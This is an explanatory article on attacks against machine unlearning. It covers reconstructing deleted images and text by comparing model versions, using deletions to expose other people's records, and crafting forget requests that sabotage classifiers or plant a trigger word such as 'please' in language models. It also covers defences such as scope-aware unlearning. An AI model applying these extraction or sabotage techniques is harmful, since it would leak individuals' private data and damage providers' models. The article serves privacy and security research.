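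Returning only the predicted label also brought the attack close to guessing, because deleting one record seldom changes that label. But according to the survey *Machine Unlearning: Taxonomy, Metrics, Applications, Challenges, and Prospects* (Na Li and colleagues, 2024), a later attack got round this defence by repeatedly making small changes to the candidate record and watching when the label changed, though this needed a lot of computing power.

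### Recovering images and their classes

Chen and colleagues' attacker must already have the record. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, asked whether an attacker could recover the contents of a deleted image without already having a candidate image. Their attacker is a cloud company that hosts a classifier for its developer, so it has the model's weights from before and after the deletion.

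The attack starts from the difference between the model's weights before and after unlearning. If the developer unlearned with one step of gradient ascent, that difference is the step size times the gradient on the forget set. The attacker then computes the gradient on a random image and keeps adjusting the image until its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the forget set's.

The recovered pictures were clear enough to identify the object when a one-step approximate method deleted a single image. After full retraining, most were not, although some were recognisable when the private training set had only eight images. Retraining involves random choices that also change the weights, which obscures the effect of the missing image. In Bertran and colleagues' linear models, the data determine the weights exactly, which may be why retraining gave no protection. For neural networks,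 methods that use a forget set to save computation can therefore leak more about its contents than retraining does.

Larger batches made recovery harder but not impossible. When Hu and colleagues unlearned 128 images together, they could still pick out five readable reconstructions.

Ordinary users, who can only submit images and see the predicted probabilities, could learn which class the deleted images belonged to, and in a medical model that class could be a diagnosis. Hu and colleagues built ten test images per class that the old model classified with near certainty, then looked for the class in which the new model's confidence had dropped most. There were ten classes with about 50 private training images each. When they removed a tenth of a class, this method correctly identified nine of the ten classes under approximate unlearning, but only three under retraining. When they removed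 a whole class, it identified all ten under approximate unlearning and nine under retraining.

They also tried three defences for the weights. Adding enough noise to blur the reconstructions reduced the model's accuracy by about 7%, and deleting enough of its less important weights to do the same reduced it by at least 17%. Training the unlearned model a little further on 100 additional images also blurred the reconstructions, but it raised accuracy by between 6% and 17%, depending on the setting. The extra training changes the weights in ways unrelated to the deleted image. They concluded that all three defences heavily sacrifice the model's usefulness, but their results don't support this for the extra training. That defence looks promising, though an attacker who knew about it might adapt to it.

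### Extracting text from a retrained language model

When a language model has memorised a passage, the right opening words can make that passage determine what the model writes next. The source document's tiny share of the training data doesn't prevent this, because a memorised passage isn't diluted the way one salary is in an average of a thousand.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested whether exact unlearning prevents extraction. They fine-tuned two small language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, on several collections of text. They then repeated the fine-tuning from the pretrained weights, leaving out a tenth of the text. Their attacker has both fine-tuned versions of a model, or at least the probabilities that both assign to each next word, and knows how each deleted passage begins.

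The attacker looks for words that the old model finds much more likely than the new one does. If $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the two probabilities for a candidate word, the attacker scores it by

$$\frac{p_{\text{old}}^{\,w}}{p_{\text{new}}^{\,w-1}},$$

where $w$ sets how much the difference counts. Suppose the text so far is a patient's name and birth date, followed by "diagnosed with". The old model gives "diabetes" a probability of 0.40 and "asthma" 0.30, so on its own it would write "diabetes". The new model gives "diabetes" 0.50 and "asthma" 0.05. With $w = 2$, "diabetes" scores $0.40^2/0.50 = 0.32$ and "asthma" scores $0.30^2/0.05 = 1.8$. The attacker picks "asthma", because that is the word whose probability collapsed when the record went. A filter removes words that the old model considers very unlikely, since dividing by a tiny number could otherwise give nonsense a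 high score.

The table shows how often the attacker recovered the rest of a deleted passage in full.

| Deleted text | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Fictitious authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Fictitious authors | Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
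| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Retraining protected the deleted text from anyone who had only the new version, but someone who had kept the old one could extract more than they could before the deletion. In most rows, though, the old version alone accounts for more than half of the leak. Wu and colleagues got a similar result with 1,000 synthetic patient records, where the recovery rate rose from 14% with the old version to 21% with both.

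These are small models by current standards, and the attacker usually knew half of each passage. Having both versions also helped less when the original model had memorised the text more strongly, because the attacker could then recover more from that model alone.

Batching didn't help here, since the share of text that Wu and colleagues deleted made little difference to the results, probably because the known opening words already single out one passage. Adding unrelated text during retraining, up to ten times the amount removed, reduced extraction only slightly. This is less encouraging than Hu and colleagues' result with additional images, although the two studies attacked very different models. Heavy noise during training reduced the attack's success to about the level achieved with the old version alone, but it also left the model barely better on the remaining text than it had been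 before fine-tuning.

### Who has both versions

All four of these attacks need access to both versions of the model. Bertran and colleagues' attack and Hu and colleagues' image recovery need both sets of weights, while the others can work from outputs.

For an open-weight model, which anyone can download, outsiders often have both the original and the updated version. People keep old copies, for instance because they have built fine-tuned versions on them, and the developer can't recall those copies after publishing an update. Anyone with an old copy can extract memorised text from it directly, and the update makes this easier.

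A provider that offers a model only through its own service has more control because it can switch off the old version, but it can't erase answers that users have already saved. Chen and colleagues' attacker needs only the saved output for one candidate record. Wu and colleagues suggest that their attack could also run on saved probabilities, but this seems difficult. Once the attacker chooses a different word from the one the old model wrote, the next step needs the old model's probabilities for the changed sentence, which users may not have saved. Many chatbots also return text without full probabilities, which rules out the simplest form of both attacks.

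Requesters are well placed to compare the model before and after the change, since they know roughly when it will happen and, as *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) points out, can typically use both versions. They already know their own data, so they pose a risk to the people whose records stay in the training set. Cloud hosts and the provider's staff may have both sets of weights, regardless of what the public can see.

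Withholding the old version is therefore a useful defence for a closed service, but it may not hide everything. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) explores whether an attacker can identify the forgotten class by trying to reconstruct typical inputs for each class from the updated model. An obvious gap can also attract attention without a technical attack, as happened when ChatGPT failed to write "David Mayer".

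### Replacing the forget set with a stored gradient

Newatia and colleagues propose a method called RELOAD that lets a provider delete the requested records immediately and unlearn them later. At the end of training, the provider stores the gradient of the total loss over the whole training set $D$. The total loss is a sum over examples, so for a forget set $F$ and the remaining data $R$,

$$\nabla L(F) = \nabla L(D) - \nabla L(R).$$

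When a request arrives, the provider deletes $F$, computes the gradient on $R$ and subtracts it from the stored total. This gives the gradient needed for an ascent step without requiring the examples in $F$. RELOAD takes one such step, resets the weights that seem most closely tied to $F$, and trains the model on $R$ until its performance recovers.

The method worked well on image classifiers. After unlearning a random tenth of a standard image dataset, the model's accuracy on the forgotten images was within 0.3 percentage points of a fully retrained model's. Ordinary gradient ascent was 18.8 points away, even though it had access to those images. The method does require the provider to store an extra number for every weight in the model and keep the remaining data available.

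RELOAD performs the same subtraction as the salary example. An employer who deletes the entry for 70,000 but keeps the old total of 250,000 hasn't really deleted it, because anyone with the other four salaries can work it out. Newatia and colleagues accept that the stored gradient contains information about the data. They require only that individual examples be difficult to recover in practice. They argue that this is the case because known techniques for reconstructing data from gradients need the number of examples or make restrictive assumptions, and usually produce unrecognisable images.

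That is a good defense against a thief who steals only the stored gradient, which mixes together every example in the training set. It is weaker against an insider who also has the old weights and the remaining data. The insider can compute the remaining data's gradient, subtract it from the stored one, and check the request log to see how many records the provider deleted. If the provider deleted only one, the difference is that record's exact gradient. Bertran and colleagues rebuilt records from just estimates of this gradient, though only for simple models.

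If everything about an employee except the salary is still on file, the insider may be able to find the salary without reconstructing anything, by computing the gradient for each plausible salary and seeing which one matches. A provider could limit the danger by destroying the stored gradient and the old weights as soon as unlearning is finished. It could also process several requests together, so that the subtraction gives only the sum of their gradients. With RELOAD, the provider wouldn't have to keep the raw records while it waited to fill a batch, but the old model would stay in use for longer.

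Storing full gradients is impractical for large language models, so Newatia and colleagues designed a separate version that stores none. The provider writes questions about the target, such as "Who is Harry Potter?", and uses the model's answers to find and change the relevant weights. On the TOFU benchmark, which uses fictitious authors, this worked when the target was 1% of the authors. At 5% and 10%, the model forgot the targets but did not regain its other abilities.

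Newatia and colleagues acknowledge that this version offers "weaker privacy guarantees", because the questions name what the provider is trying to remove. In their experiments, they sent the model's answers about each target to a second language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which wrote a more detailed prompt to draw out related knowledge. This was harmless because the targets were invented authors. But if a provider did the same for the man with the lawsuit, it could also send another company whatever its model had memorised about him, unless it ran the second model itself.

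## How one person's deletion can expose other people's data

The attacks above mostly recover data that somebody asked the provider to delete. Deletions can also expose the data of people who did not request deletion, even if the provider retrains from scratch every time. The simplest example in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) is the median.

Suppose five employees earn 30,000, 40,000, 50,000, 60,000 and 70,000, and their employer publishes the median, 50,000. The best-paid employee then has her salary deleted. If the employer takes the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 40,000, which is exactly what one remaining colleague earns. She could not have learned this without deleting her own salary, and the colleague had no say in it. If the employer had published averages instead, the deletion would have exposed her own salary.

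Something similar can happen with k-means clustering, which sorts data into groups and reports each group's average. Suppose an algorithm has sorted the numbers 1, 2, 3, 6, 8, 9 and 16 into two groups, with averages of 3 and 11. An attacker who owns the 16 has it deleted. This lowers the upper group's average, so the 6 is now closer to that group and moves into it, and the lower group's average falls to 2. An attacker who knows that the lower group shrank from four numbers to three can calculate that its total fell from 12 to 6, so the number that moved was 6. The attacker can often work out the group sizes too, since they must be whole numbers that fit the published averages. In simulations by Cohen and colleagues, an attacker who controlled a share of the data and knew the number of points identified several points belonging to others.

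Even the first published median is somebody's exact salary, so one could blame the statistic rather than the deletions for the leak. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for a task that is safe to perform once and becomes unsafe only when people delete data.

### A counting task

They adapted an attack from *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2021), which is about statistics published repeatedly as the data changes. Suppose a clinic's private dataset lists each patient's name once, and an attacker has added six copies of every name in town. After each round of deletions, the clinic publishes the number of names whose count in the dataset leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The table follows Ana, who is a patient, and Ben, who isn't.

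| Stage | Ana's count | Ben's count |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 (remainder 1) | 6 (remainder 0) |
| After two planted copies go | 5 (remainder 2) | 4 (remainder 1) |
| After a third goes | 4 (remainder 1) | 3 (remainder 0) |

At the start, no count leaves a remainder of 2, so the clinic publishes 0 whatever the private list contains. When the attacker deletes two planted copies of Ana's name, the number rises to 1, which reveals that she is a patient. Deleting a third copy returns the number to 0, so the attacker can test Ben next. The number stays at 0 after the attacker deletes two copies of Ben's name, so he is not a patient.

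The attacker can also test a group of names at once by deleting two copies of each. The published number is then the number of patients in the group, which helps the attacker if the clinic adds noise. Any single record changes the published number by at most 1, so an error of about $1/\varepsilon$ is enough to make one answer differentially private. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an error of about 10 hides whether Ana is a patient. But that much error doesn't protect the list from someone who tests many overlapping groups. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Dwork and Yekhanin that, with $n$ possible names, approximate counts for $n$ well-chosen groups are enough to reconstruct almost the whole list, unless the errors are of order $\sqrt{n}$. For a million names, the errors would have to be about 1,000.

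This version of the attack takes an implausible number of planted records. The attacker needs to plant $3n$ copies of each of the $n$ names, which comes to three million records for a town of 1,000 people.

### The reconstruction theorem

Cohen and colleagues then redesigned the task so that the attacker needs far fewer records. The new dataset contains the private items and some blank records that belong to the attacker. The task now includes a fixed sequence of $n$ groups to count, divided into batches of $t$, and the number of blank records determines which batch the algorithm must count. Each time the attacker deletes enough blanks, the algorithm has to count the next batch, and by the end the attacker has an approximate count for every group.

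Moving on by one batch takes $3k$ deletions, where $k$ is the error the task tolerates in counting the blanks, so the attacker needs $3kn/t$ records in total. The batches must be small compared with $n$, or a private algorithm couldn't answer even one accurately.

The resulting theorem shows that, without deletions, a differentially private algorithm can solve the task accurately, with both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ approaching zero as the dataset grows. But once records can be deleted, any algorithm that keeps its answers accurate allows an attacker who controls $\omega(1)$ records and sees every output to reconstruct almost all the other records. Retraining from scratch after each deletion is one such algorithm.

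The notation $\omega(1)$ means a number that eventually exceeds any fixed limit as the dataset grows, however slowly. One example is the natural logarithm of $n$, which is about 14 when $n$ is a million and 21 when $n$ is a billion. The attacker's share of the dataset can therefore shrink towards zero, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any fixed number of records, such as ten, will always be enough.

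The first part uses a weaker form of differential privacy than usual. Researchers normally set $\delta$ well below $1/n$ because an algorithm that publishes one random person's raw data satisfies the definition with $\delta = 1/n$ (Harrison and Leeman, 2026, *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting*). Cohen and colleagues require only that $\delta$ approach zero, which they point out still prevents an attacker from reconstructing even 1% of the records. The theorem still holds under stricter settings, but the attacker needs more records, a number that grows faster than $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$.

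The theorem proves only that such tasks exist, so it doesn't show that every model leaks this way. Cohen and colleagues designed this task so that each batch of deletions forces the algorithm to answer new queries about the private data, which chatbots are not trained to do. The attacker also needs to see a new output after each batch. A provider that processed all the deletions together would reveal far less, although an attacker could spread the requests out over time.

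Still, the theorem shows that a provider can't, in general, guarantee the privacy of people whose data remains just by matching what retraining would have produced. Checking requests against the training corpus wouldn't help either, because the attacker's records are in it.

### Requests that depend on earlier outputs

Many unlearning guarantees assume that people decide what to delete without looking at the model. In practice, they often request deletion because of something they learned from the model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) calls such requests adaptive and shows that they can break a method that otherwise matches retraining exactly.

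The method, called SISA, saves computation by splitting the training data at random into parts, or shards, and training a separate model on each. The models then vote on every answer. When someone deletes a record, the provider retrains only the models whose shards contained it.

In a toy example, Gupta and colleagues use three shards, two copies of every training example, and models that recognise only the examples in their own shard. The vote is right when the two copies are in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time. If requesters delete exactly the examples that the vote gets right, only the pairs that share a shard remain, and the vote gets all of them wrong. Retraining from scratch would split the remaining data again, and the vote would be right about two thirds of the time, so SISA no longer matches retraining.

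Gupta and colleagues found the same failure in real image classifiers when the provider published the separate models. They guessed which shard each image was in from which model was most confident about it, then deleted the images from half the shards. Adding modest noise during training stopped this attack and reduced accuracy only slightly. They also prove that a provider can restore the guarantee by using differential privacy to hide the random choices in training, but concede that the proven bounds are too weak to be useful in most realistic settings.

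Full retraining with fresh random choices avoids that problem, but not another described in *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023). Suppose a provider publishes the sum of $-2$, $2$ and a secret number that is either $-1$ or $1$. The sum equals the secret number. Everyone whose number has the same sign as the sum then asks for deletion. These deletions leave only $2$ if the secret number was $-1$, and only $-2$ if it was $1$.

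Either way, the secret number is gone and the new sum is exactly what retraining would give. But someone who knows how people react can work out the secret number from the new sum alone, because it influenced what other people deleted. In Chourasia and Shah's more realistic version, a model reveals that a certain person was in the training data, and many members of that person's group then ask for deletion. The next model reflects less of the group's data, which can reveal the person's affiliation even after their own record is gone.

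Chourasia and Shah also prove that, when deletion requests are adaptive, a provider can't protect deleted records unless its models protect the remaining records too.

Honest people may need to make adaptive requests too. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* describes a hypothetical company that lets the public test a model before it publishes the weights. Bob finds that the model doesn't repeat his personal information, so he doesn't ask for deletion. The company then processes everyone else's requests together. The model it publishes does repeat Bob's information, and by then it is too late for him to request deletion.

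### The privacy onion effect

Experimental evidence suggests that other people's deletions can increase someone's exposure, though it concerns membership inference, not repeated text. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled images, and ranked the images by how easily an attacker could tell whether they were in the training data. The most exposed images were generally unusual or mislabelled. They removed the 5,000 most exposed, retrained, and attacked the other 45,000 again.

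At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the attack detected 0.1% of those 45,000 images before the removal and 0.6% after it. Removing the most exposed images had made others easier to detect. The overall detection rate still fell, from 1.5% of the full set to 0.6% of the remaining images, but by much less than one would expect from removing the easiest targets.

Removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain this. Carlini and colleagues think that an unusual image is partly hidden by similar images that are even more unusual, and stands out once they are gone. To test this, they took the ten images whose exposure had risen most, excluding any with duplicates, and measured the attacker's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for always being right. Removing the original 5,000 images had raised the average advantage from 0.42 to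 0.80. Removing just 25 images, chosen separately for each target, produced more than half of that rise. For ten randomly chosen targets, the same procedure raised the average only from 0.34 to 0.42, so the effect is much weaker for typical images.

A malicious requester could in principle expose a particular person by deleting the records that hide them. But the requester would need the right to delete those records and would need to know which ones matter. To find out which records mattered, Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 models on random parts of the dataset in their main experiment.

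Honest deletion requests could have a similar effect by accident, since the most exposed people have the most reason to make them. A privacy test can also go out of date, because someone whose record tests as safe today may become easier to identify after a few other people's records are deleted.

In *The Impact of Generalization Techniques* (2024), as researchers removed three layers of outliers from image data, they found newly vulnerable images and accuracy declined. Both studies used image classifiers, so they don't measure how strong the effect is in large language models.

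### A definition of safety for people who stay

Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, argue that retraining was never a privacy standard because it determines what the outputs should be but doesn't limit what a series of outputs reveals. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a separate requirement for protecting undeleted data.

Let $A(D)$ be an algorithm's first output on a dataset $D$, and let $A(D, y_1, \ldots, y_i)$ be its output after people delete the records $y_1$ to $y_i$. The algorithm is "$k$-undeleted-safe" if there is a procedure $\mathrm{Sim}$, called a simulator, such that for every dataset and every sequence of $m \le k$ deletions,

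$$\mathrm{Sim}\big(A(D), y_1, \ldots, y_m\big) \approx \big(A(D),\, A(D, y_1),\, \ldots,\, A(D, y_1, \ldots, y_m)\big).$$

The sign $\approx$ means that the two sides are hard to tell apart under a chosen standard. The simulator receives only the first output and the deleted records. If it can convincingly imitate all the later outputs, those outputs reveal nothing further about the people whose records remain. Stricter versions of the definition cover attackers who choose their deletions, or even which records to control, after seeing earlier outputs.

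An exact sum passes this test, because anyone who knows the first total and the deleted salary can work out the new total by subtraction. The median fails, because a simulator given only the first median of 50,000 and the deleted salary of 70,000 can't compute the next median, 40,000. A public bulletin board, where people can post messages and later remove them, also passes. Some earlier definitions rule out sums and bulletin boards, because they require that other people see the same thing they would have seen if the deleted record had never existed.

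By design, the definition doesn't cover what the first output reveals or what a deletion reveals about the deleted record. It also doesn't require the provider to delete anything, so a provider that published one answer and ignored every later request would satisfy it. It can therefore supplement a definition of unlearning but can't replace one.

Cohen and colleagues also show how to design algorithms that meet it. Suppose the employer adds noise to the true total of 250,000 and publishes 253,000. When someone deletes a salary of 70,000, the employer subtracts exactly that amount and publishes 183,000. The error remains 3,000 however many people leave, and the original noise still protects everyone who stays.

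The same idea works for approximate medians if the provider keeps noisy counts of how many values fall in each range. It also works for models that can be computed from a fairly small set of sums chosen in advance. Ordinary neural networks can't be computed this way, because each training step depends on the weights from the previous one, so nobody can list the necessary sums beforehand.

### Differential privacy over every release

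A stronger defence is to add enough noise that all the outputs together satisfy differential privacy. This prevents the reconstruction attack and also protects deleted records. But an attacker can combine many outputs, so each one generally needs more noise than it would if it were the only one released.

For simple statistics, protecting deleted data adds a modest amount of error. Harrison and Leeman prove that a running count, published after each of $n$ updates, must have error that grows like $\log^2 n$ under the strictest form of differential privacy. Going from a thousand updates to a million roughly quadruples the error. The employer's noisy total avoids this growth only because it leaves the deleted salaries unprotected.

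Other tasks require much larger errors to protect privacy. *Counting Distinct Elements in the Turnstile Model with Differential Privacy* (2023) studies how to count the different items in a dataset as people add and delete records. The error over $T$ updates must grow at least like $T^{1/4}$, whereas a single private count can be far more accurate. The conflict between accuracy and privacy is even sharper in the task behind the reconstruction theorem, where any algorithm that stays accurate reveals almost the whole dataset. Differential privacy over all the outputs would prevent this only by making some answers too inaccurate to solve the task.

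A provider might want both this protection and outputs that match retraining. Kaplan and colleagues show that for sums, histograms and some kinds of clustering, matching retraining adds no significant error beyond what privacy already requires. But *Continual Differential Privacy versus Retroactivity* (Cohen, Dick and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two requirements can conflict. It constructs a task with $T$ updates for which privacy alone allows an error that grows like a power of $\log T$, but the two requirements together force the error to grow at least like $T^{1/18}$. Since $T^{1/18}$ is only about 2 for a million updates, the result doesn't show that the conflict matters at practical scales.

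## Fabricated and altered examples that damage the model

The attackers in the previous section delete real records to learn about other people. Someone who only wants to damage a model can ask the provider to forget examples that were never in the training data. These examples would not affect retraining, but gradient ascent trains the model against anything in the forget set. Honest requesters can cause harm this way by accident, as the experiment with fictitious authors showed, but an attacker can do far more by designing the examples for that purpose.

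### Searching for the most harmful images

Huang and colleagues studied an attacker who takes ordinary training images and alters their pixels before asking the provider to forget them. The attacker wants the alterations that will leave the model with the largest possible error on the data it should keep. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $X$ the submitted images, and $U(\theta, X)$ the weights after the provider has unlearned $X$. If $L_R$ is the loss on the retained data, the attacker tries to solve

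$$\max_X \; L_R\big(U(\theta, X)\big).$$

This objective is nested because scoring one candidate set of images requires the attacker to run the unlearning and then measure the updated model's error on the retained data.

A toy model shows how a single update can do so much damage. Suppose the model has one weight, $w = 1$, and labels a number $x$ as positive if $wx > 0$, and that one step of gradient ascent on a positive example $x$ lowers $w$ by $0.4x$. An honest request to forget the number 1 leaves $w = 0.6$, and the model still labels everything correctly. If the requester changes the example to 3, $w$ falls to $-0.2$ and the model gets every nonzero number wrong.

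Tripling a number is an obvious change, but small changes to many of an image's thousands of pixels can also add up. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear model, slightly altered examples can make the unlearned model misclassify all the retained data.

The attacker can have one of two levels of access. An attacker with full access has the model's weights and can calculate how the final error depends on each pixel. An attacker with query access sees only error measurements, and so tries random changes to the images to estimate which changes raise the final error. In the main experiments, both attackers know the unlearning method and have some of the training data.

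Query access is a strong assumption because the attacker must see the error on retained data after unlearning each of many candidate sets. A provider is unlikely to process a long series of trial requests and undo each one. An attacker could run the trials privately on a copy of the model, but someone with a copy already has full access.

### How much accuracy the classifiers lost

Huang and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes. The provider used gradient ascent alone, with a retain loss, or with a penalty for drifting from the old model. Each request contained 10 to 100 images. An ordinary request to forget ten CIFAR-10 images did little harm, leaving an average error of 3.8% on the retained images.

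With full access, the attack reduced test accuracy to as little as 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%, and 0.4% on ImageNet, where it would score 0.1%. The CIFAR-10 model therefore did worse than chance, like the toy model whose answers all flipped. With query access, the lowest accuracies were 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on ImageNet.

These are the worst cases from a search over attack settings and several starting sets of images. Typical results with query access were less severe and much less predictable. On ImageNet, requests with 50 altered images lowered accuracy on retained data by an average of 55.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 45.6 and a maximum of 94.6.

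The size of the CIFAR-10 effect under query access is also uncertain. The preprint's text reports a drop of up to 89.6 points on retained images, but the largest drop in its results table is 42.1. The abstract of the published version repeats the test accuracy of 8.5%, which fits the 89.6-point drop but doesn't explain the table's lower figure. The text and table also differ for ImageNet, where the table has the larger drop (94.6 points, against 80.3 in the text). Query access was still clearly enough to do serious damage on both datasets.

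The attacker can also target one class. Huang and colleagues changed the objective to maximise the error on a chosen CIFAR-10 class. Accuracy on that class fell sharply, while accuracy on the others fell by less than 10%. An attacker might prefer this because a model that fails on every class is easy to notice.

### Attackers who know less

An attacker doesn't need to know exactly which unlearning method the provider uses. When Huang and colleagues designed a request of 20 images for one of the three methods and submitted it to a provider using another, accuracy on retained images still fell by at least 91 percentage points in the worst case. This isn't very surprising, since all three methods contain the same gradient ascent term.

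They also tested whether the attacker needs access to the provider's model or any of its training data. In the transfer test, the attacker trained a separate classifier on CIFAR-10, used full access to that classifier to design the request, and submitted the request to the provider. In the other two tests, the attacker could query the provider's model but started from random pixels in one test and from images in CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, in the other. The table shows the drop in accuracy on the retained images, in percentage points. The transfer column gives the largest of five results.

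| Images in the request | Designed on another model | Started from random pixels | Started from CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.0 | 67.1 | 30.7 |
| 20 | 37.4 | 65.3 | 26.6 |
| 50 | 14.2 | 44.2 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 20.9 | 8.6 |

The transfer test is probably the most realistic of these, because the attacker never sees the results of trial unlearning on the provider's model. But the two models shared an architecture and a training dataset, so the attacker still knew a lot. The random pixels look nothing like training data, and Huang and colleagues expect a provider who checked requests to catch them.

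Smaller requests did more damage in all three tests, so a provider can't protect itself by accepting only small requests. With query access, this is probably because each extra image gives the attacker more pixels to search over.

### Over-unlearning

An attacker who can't simulate the unlearning can still do damage. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a developer who trains an image classifier and hands it to a cloud company. The company runs the model and processes deletion requests but doesn't hold the training data. The attacker contributed some of that data and, like any other user, can submit images and see the model's predicted probabilities.

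Honest requests can also make a model less accurate, so Hu and colleagues count only the extra loss of accuracy, which they call over-unlearning. Suppose a model recognises 90% of dogs, and forgetting some genuine dog pictures would lower this to 88%. If forgetting altered versions of the same pictures lowers it to 80%, the extra loss is 8 percentage points.

Hu and colleagues first tried blending, in which the attacker overlays each image to be forgotten with one from another class, hoping the model will forget something about that class too. On CIFAR-10, half-and-half blends of 2,000 aeroplanes with cats lowered accuracy on cats by 8.1 points more than an honest request did. With 400 images, the extra loss was 1.4 points. Blending had no measurable effect on two harder datasets, and in a conference talk they called it "not stable".

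The attack worked much better when the attacker made small changes to an image to push it close to the model's decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another. The altered images still look normal to a person. The changes probably work because gradient ascent makes larger updates on examples that the model is unsure about.

Before unlearning, the CIFAR-10 model recognised 87.8% of aeroplanes. This fell to 81.7% after an honest request to forget 400 aeroplane pictures, and to about 29.5% after a request with altered versions of those pictures. With 2,000 altered pictures, it fell to around 2%. Accuracy over all ten classes fell much less, to about 66% with 2,000 altered pictures, compared with 78.7% after the honest request.

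The attacker could also influence which mistakes the model made. In one test, Hu and colleagues altered 2,000 aeroplane images to move them towards the model's boundary between aeroplanes and cats. Of 878 test aeroplanes that the original model had labelled correctly, the model called five cats after an honest request and as many as 378 cats after the altered request.

This attack needs much more data than Huang and colleagues' attack. The 2,000 pictures were half of the aeroplanes used for training, and few individuals would have contributed that many. The results also depended on the model and the class. With 400 pictures, pushing lowered overall accuracy by about 6 points on one architecture but by 1 to 3 points on another, and by 2 to 5 points when the pictures came from other classes. However, the attack requires only ordinary use of the model, so an actual user could carry it out. *Flexible,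 Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) develops more attacks of this kind.

### Common words as a signal to forget

Language models have a different weakness, which an attacker can exploit without seeing the model. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier findings that unlearning often leaves the knowledge in the model and trains it to respond as if it didn't have that knowledge when certain words appear. Suppose a model has unlearned a book called "Watermelon on the Moon". If a user asks in one prompt who wrote the book and where the Eiffel Tower is, the model may fail to answer either question.

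The forget loss doesn't tell the model which words should act as the signal. For a text $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, gradient ascent minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

which lowers the probability of every word given the words before it. When the model reaches "Watermelon" in a sentence that begins "The author of Watermelon on the Moon", the preceding words are just "The author of". The update therefore links those common words to forgetting, though they have nothing to do with the book in particular.

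An attacker can strengthen this link by making a harmless word more common in the forget set. Ren and colleagues reworded about a third of the questions in a forget set to include "please". The added words made up only about 2% of the text. The questions still read naturally and were about the right targets, so they didn't look like an attack.

They tested this on TOFU with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They had the models unlearn a tenth of the fictitious authors, then asked about the remaining ones, real authors and general facts about the world. The score is the share of the correct answer that appears in the model's answer. The two middle columns give the score after an honest request, followed by the score after the altered one. The last column gives the score after the altered request when the provider used a remedy described below.

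| Model | Unlearning method | Ordinary questions | Questions with "please" | With "please", using the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.702 → 0.752 | 0.683 → 0.160 | 0.684 |
| Llama | NPO | 0.734 → 0.765 | 0.732 → 0.217 | 0.734 |
| Llama | Training to say "I don't know" | 0.549 → 0.574 | 0.496 → 0.164 | 0.596 |
| Mistral | Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.426 → 0.378 | 0.405 → 0.056 | 0.216 |
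| Mistral | NPO | 0.573 → 0.584 | 0.556 → 0.012 | 0.198 |
| Mistral | Training to say "I don't know" | 0.499 → 0.515 | 0.437 → 0.192 | 0.373 |

The altered request barely affected ordinary questions, and in five of the six cases the model did slightly better on them than after the honest request. But adding "please" to the same questions made most of the answers useless. The damage varied between runs. For Llama with gradient ascent, the score averaged 0.160 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.188.

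The "I don't know" method seems to suppress the answers without removing them from the model. On questions with "please", Llama gave the correct answers a probability of 0.561 after the altered request and 0.594 after the honest one, even though its written answers had become much worse. With the other two methods, this probability fell by about half or more.

The effect was weaker for real people. Ren and colleagues also unlearned celebrities from RWKU, using passages of text and the word "then". Scores on prompts containing that word were 15% to 51% lower than after an honest request, depending on the model and method.

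An honest requester might cause this problem by accident. If the man with the lawsuit writes "please" in many of his questions, his forget set will resemble the attacker's. Providers also have good reason to accept reworded examples, because Wang and colleagues found that unlearning still works when the wording isn't exact.

### Teaching the model when to forget

A retain set doesn't prevent this; all the methods in the table used one. The forget loss trains the model to act ignorant when the signal is present, and the retain loss trains it to answer normally when the signal is absent. Neither trains it to handle the signal in a question about something else.

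Ren and colleagues' remedy, scope-aware unlearning, adds examples of exactly that case. During training, the provider joins a prompt $x_f$ from the forget set to a prompt $x$ from the retain set and trains the model to give the correct answer $y$ to the retain prompt. If $L_u$ is the original unlearning objective, the new one is

$$\min_\theta \; L_u(\theta) + \mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(y \mid x_f \oplus x;\, \theta)\big],$$

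where $\oplus$ means joining the two prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such pairs, and $\mu$ sets how much the extra term counts. The provider doesn't have to work out which words the attacker chose, because the model learns to ignore all the words in the forget prompt when it answers the other question.

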